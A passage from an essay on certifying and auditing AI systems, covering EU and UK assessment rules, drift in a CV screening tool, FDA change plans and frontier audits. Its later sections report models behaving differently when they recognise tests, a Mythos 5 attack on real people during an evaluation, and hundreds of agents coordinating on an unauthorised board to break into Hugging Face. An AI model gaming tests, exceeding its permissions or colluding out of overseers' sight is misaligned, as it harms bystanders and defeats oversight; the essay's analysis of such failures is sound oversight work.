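The EU had serious reasons for choosing internal control for CV tools. The preamble to the AI Act notes that professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, and that the risks here are different. A laboratory that tests lifts has no particular insight into discrimination. The maker also knows the system best and can test it during development without waiting for an outside certifier.

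In 2023 the EU had to postpone deadlines for existing devices under its medical-device law, some until the end of 2028, largely because notified bodies, the companies that assess the devices, could not handle the applications in time. AI could make this shortage worse. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, warned that detailed qualification rules would force them to employ a large staff, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. Team-NB also asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies for rising costs. Its members would benefit from that money, but the medical-device delays make its warning about capacity believable.

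The main argument against self-assessment is that outsiders have little reason to believe the result. Autischer and colleagues had no sales at stake, yet they passed their own emotion-recognition model even though its accuracy for older people was well below their minimum. TÜV-Verband wants more independent assessment, and its members, who include TÜV Rheinland, would earn fees from it. On 3 December 2026, commenting on a European Parliament committee's vote on medical-device reform, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

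The results from Gujarat weaken the case for simply requiring a third party. Auditors there failed to report most of the plants over the limit, so self-reporting by the plants could hardly have been much worse. A false certificate may do more harm than a company's own declaration, because people rely on it more. For the CV tool, internal control combined with surprise re-checks by a public authority might well be more reliable than a compulsory certificate from a body that the maker picks and pays, and would need fewer experts. But the authority would need enough staff to do the re-checks, and New York's experience is not encouraging.

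### Britain starts with the auditors' skills

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to improve the assessors. It uses "assurance" for all the ways of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It counts more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people, though independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of that market. The government acknowledges that the quality of their services is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

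The roadmap compares three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. Certifying AI products was outside its scope. The government chose to start with individuals because it considered the market too immature for the other two.

It gives several reasons not to start by certifying the firms' processes. Certification can be slow and expensive, which would hurt small firms most. Cybersecurity certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many companies decided against it because of the cost. AI assurance firms also tailor their services to each client, so there is often no fixed process to certify. Because good practice is still developing, a certificate could suggest "consensus where it does not exist" and make it harder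 for a firm to change its methods later.

Accreditation is similarly difficult because there are few standards to accredit anyone against. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, but that covers only the certification of AI management systems.

The government therefore planned a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, define the skills the work requires, and establish what information assessors need from their clients. According to techUK, BCS, the professional body for computing, now leads the work on creating a profession. Research for the roadmap found that firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use, and that newcomers have no clear route into the work.

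Better training would help with mistakes that auditors make out of ignorance, such as dividing by the wrong group's selection rate, but it would help less with mistakes they profit from. The roadmap lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as obstacles for the market, but doesn't mention that the company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke, and they reported it accurately once the factories had stopped paying them.

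## Certifying systems that change and models with no fixed purpose

Unlike a bicycle helmet, an algorithmic system often keeps changing after its assessment, so even an honest and skilled assessor can issue a certificate that is wrong six months later.

The maker of the CV tool may retrain it on recent hiring decisions, which produces a different model under the same name. If the tool relies on a language model from another company, that company may replace the model without telling anyone. An employer that bought the tool to rank nurses may start using it for accountants. Even if the software and its use stay the same, the mix of applicants may change, which is a form of distribution shift.

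Small changes around a model can matter as much as a new model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "configuration drift" for changes to a system's standing instructions, filters, data sources or tools that make earlier findings obsolete. This can happen even when the model itself has not changed since the audit.

### The same tool in January and June

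Suppose the CV tool marks applicants down for a career break. It selects 60% of nurses without a break and 20% of those with one, whether they are men or women. In January a certifier tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied to a hospital. In the spring the hospital advertises for nurses who want to return to work, and in June the certifier repeats the test on the latest applicants.

| | Men with a break | Women with a break | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
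|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 560 | 520 | 0.93 |
| June | 100 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 560 | 400 | 0.71 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the tool passes in January and fails in June, although nobody has changed the code. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the 95% confidence intervals, 0.86 to 1.01 in January and 0.65 to 0.78 in June, don't overlap.

The tool was arguably no better in January, when it already penalised career breaks but few of the women applying then had one. A certifier who compared applicants with and without a break would have found the penalty at once, but certifiers cannot test every characteristic that might become common later.

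They can sometimes calculate how far a result depends on who applies. If a share *w* of the women have had a break, the tool selects 0.6 − 0.4*w* of them. It selects 0.56 of the men, so the ratio falls below 0.8 when

0.6 − 0.4*w* < 0.8 × 0.56

or when *w* is above 0.38. The certificate could therefore lapse automatically once more than 38% of the female applicants have had a career break, provided the men's figures stay the same. The hospital could monitor that share without repeating the whole test.

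This works for changes in who applies, but the link between a CV and good work can also change. If the hospital replaces its equipment, years of experience with the old machines may stop predicting who will do well. Because the applications would look the same, the hospital would learn of the problem only from the performance of the nurses it hired, perhaps a year later. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor visits only once a year, so either kind of change could go unnoticed for months.

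### Approving changes in advance

American medical device regulators have dealt with this problem for longer than most. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change the device later generally has to make another submission. If the device's software improves with new data, the maker has to either file submissions often or let the product become outdated.

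In 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it the legal authority in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The procedure works as follows:

1. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on scans from new hospitals.
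2. It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains that this protocol has to include acceptance criteria, fixed in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can introduce the planned changes without a new submission for each one, as long as it follows the protocol.

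A change outside the plan may still need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether it does (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a plan worked for Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. A retrained version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test set. The developers also compared results for patient subgroups with those of the previous version to confirm that the new one was not inferior.

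When each version is compared only with the one before it, small losses can add up. Suppose a new version counts as "not inferior" if it detects at most 2 percentage points fewer of the ill patients in a subgroup. After five updates, the software could detect 10 points fewer than it did at first, although every version passed. Fibresolve's overall figures cannot keep falling this way because they must meet fixed targets. A plan could also protect subgroups by requiring each new version to be compared with the first.

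The maker of the CV tool could write a similar plan. It might retrain the tool twice a year on nursing applications and release a new version only if the false negative rates for men and women differ by no more than 0.05 and the impact ratio is at least 0.8. The plan would not cover ranking accountants. It would also require a test only when the maker changes the tool, so the maker would not detect the June failure under the plan if no update was due.

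Few makers of medical devices use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that a former FDA official counted roughly three dozen devices of all kinds with a plan, after a sharp rise in 2024. The total has probably grown since, but Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that most makers of AI devices still don't have one. The study's researchers called this a "missed opportunity". Some makers may have no changes planned, and others may not know early enough what they will want to change.

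### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance. If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system after putting it on the market, the system needs a new conformity assessment. For the CV tool, deciding whether a modification is substantial comes down to three questions:

1. Has anybody changed the system or its intended purpose? If only the applicants have changed, there is no modification.
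2. Did the provider foresee the change in its first assessment? If a system goes on learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.
3. Does an unforeseen change affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or does the change give the system a new purpose? If so, it is substantial.

A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. A recruitment agency that retrained the CV tool on its own records could therefore have to do its own assessment of the retrained tool.

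The AI Act differs from the American system mainly in who reviews the plan. The FDA examines a device maker's plan before the product goes on sale, while the maker of a CV tool assesses its own product under the AI Act. The toolmaker therefore also decides which future changes are acceptable and whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and a maker in a hurry has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't.

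Because no one changed the tool between January and June, only monitoring after sale could reveal the failure. The Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. Those organisations must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days.

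For the CV tool, the provider could tell employers to send it the selection rates for men and women every month, along with the share who have had a career break. This would probably have revealed the problem by June. But the method depends on employers recording applicants' sex and sending the figures, and a small employer might wait years for enough applicants to show a clear difference. Monitoring also reveals a fault only after the tool has turned people away.

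### Models with no single use

All these procedures compare a system with its intended purpose. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, may rank CVs for one customer, write software for a second and answer medical questions for a third. The rule of three requires test cases that resemble those the system will handle in use, but nobody can draw a representative sample of uses that customers have not yet thought of.

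Evaluators therefore run narrower tests of whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack, and whether it tends to deceive its users. Good results are useful, but an employer can't learn from them how the model treats nurses with a career break, so somebody still has to assess the CV tool built on the model.

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. The code is voluntary, and developers who follow it receive no certificate.

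Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for evaluators early enough and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

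After release, signatories should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including versions with few safeguards. They also have to send the Commission an updated report when they have reason to think their original justification no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. This deals with outdated assessments better than a certificate that lasts for years.

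The exception for similar models is the weak point, because updates are usually similar to earlier models and the developer first judges how similar they are. Government testing is also largely voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without having it tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The code does not require testing by AISI in particular, so this was not necessarily a breach.

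### Four levels of audit for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues want regular audits of the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute set up to promote such audits. The paper's survey of outside assessment in December 2025 found that most evaluators could use a model only as ordinary customers do. Their assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders assess them again.

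The proposed audits cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest. A developer may have a well-protected public product and a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. Two components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.

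The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs in the table are rough estimates for a single engagement or, at the upper levels, for a year.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through its programming interface, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
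| 2 | Several months | Key systems in more depth, samples of test logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and internal communications about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with hardware | Several million dollars |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars |

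At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through the interface produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and, soon, the second for the leading companies. They thought the third level might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

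The levels measure how much confidence a reader can have in a finding, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could establish with little doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor, so a company that advertised only "level 3" would be telling customers very little. The auditors would compare the company with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Where all three are vague, more access would not give the auditors a clear standard for passing.

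Certification in general would benefit most from having every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them fails. The 38% limit for the CV tool is a simple example. For a language model, the assumptions might be that the developer has not given it new tools or loosened a filter, and automatic monitoring could check them daily. Deciding which changes should end a finding would be difficult. Auditors could never keep up if every small update did so, but a series of small updates they ignored could add up to a different system.

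Several authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from the proposal. But the argument that current assessments are too shallow has support beyond their own claims, because developers' publications often omit the methods or even the names of outside evaluators.

### Whether evaluators need a licence

American lawmakers have not settled who should be allowed to evaluate AI models. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).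 The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The case for unlicensed evaluators is that very few people can do the work and the methods change quickly. A licensing body might take years to set its requirements, as standards committees have, and could then exclude the researchers with the newest methods. But without licensing, a developer could hire the least demanding evaluator and publish a report that looked as good as any other.

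Brundage and colleagues prefer accreditation, with different grades and specialities. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies, which could revoke accreditation. Because accredited auditors can still depend on their clients' fees, they also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and other ways of paying auditors.

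International agreement is further off. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory could therefore decide that outside testing was not appropriate for its next model without breaking its promise.

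### Models that recognise tests

Even with better access and better auditors, a system that can detect a test can behave differently during it than in normal use. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but language models can detect tests without anyone intending it.

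AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the institute's tests of new models before release. One was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real cases, recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. It would then fail only 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%, of the tests. The probability that it gets through 300 tests without a failure is

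(1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The certifier could use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, although the true rate in use is 5%. The certifier would need about 7,500 tests to get 300 that the model did not recognise, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility, not how often it was sure or acted differently as a result, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. Evidence on whether considering the possibility changes behavior is mixed.

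*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

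A smaller experiment found a large effect for one model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The result may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence revealed what the test was for as well as that it was a test.

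Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test affects their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

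Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic has acknowledged that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

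Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI ran similar tests, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that one explanation is improved training and the other is that the models more often realised they were being tested. A certifier who saw only the improved scores could not tell which explanation was right, and only improved training would justify a certificate.

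### What evaluators do about it

After the Volkswagen scandal, European regulators added emissions tests on public roads. Some remedies for AI likewise check behaviour in real use. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Comparisons with real use are the hardest for a model to recognise as tests, but most of the evidence comes after people have started relying on the model.

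Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This seems right for the Mythos 5 case, where that belief led to the attack. A failure is then still evidence that something is wrong, but before relying on a clean record, the certifier needs separate evidence that the model would have behaved the same way if it had not suspected a test.

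One way to get such evidence is to run the same cases with and without signs of a test and publish the difference, which is roughly what cheema asks of Anthropic. At the second level of auditing described by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would also look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Both methods are incomplete, because researchers can remove only the signs of a test that they know about, and their tools for reading a model's internal state are still unreliable.

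### Investigating after an incident

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as three activities: audits before release, monitoring in use and investigations after something goes wrong. Investigators study what a system did in real use, so they do not have to guess whether a test resembled it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, to investigate. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

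People had thought that one or two agents were responsible, but METR found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past the evaluation. Testing one agent at a time could hardly have revealed this coordination, which supports Brundage and colleagues' warning that parts that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination.

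METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it to, whereas American air-accident investigators have a legal right to inspect wreckage and demand records whether or not the airline agrees. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement about that. Six days is also short for an incident on this scale.

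The Decoder reports that METR has since proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review the results. The same practice would suit the CV tool. An investigator could use the software and applications that must be stored for re-checks anyway to find out which applicants the tool rejected in June because of a career break.
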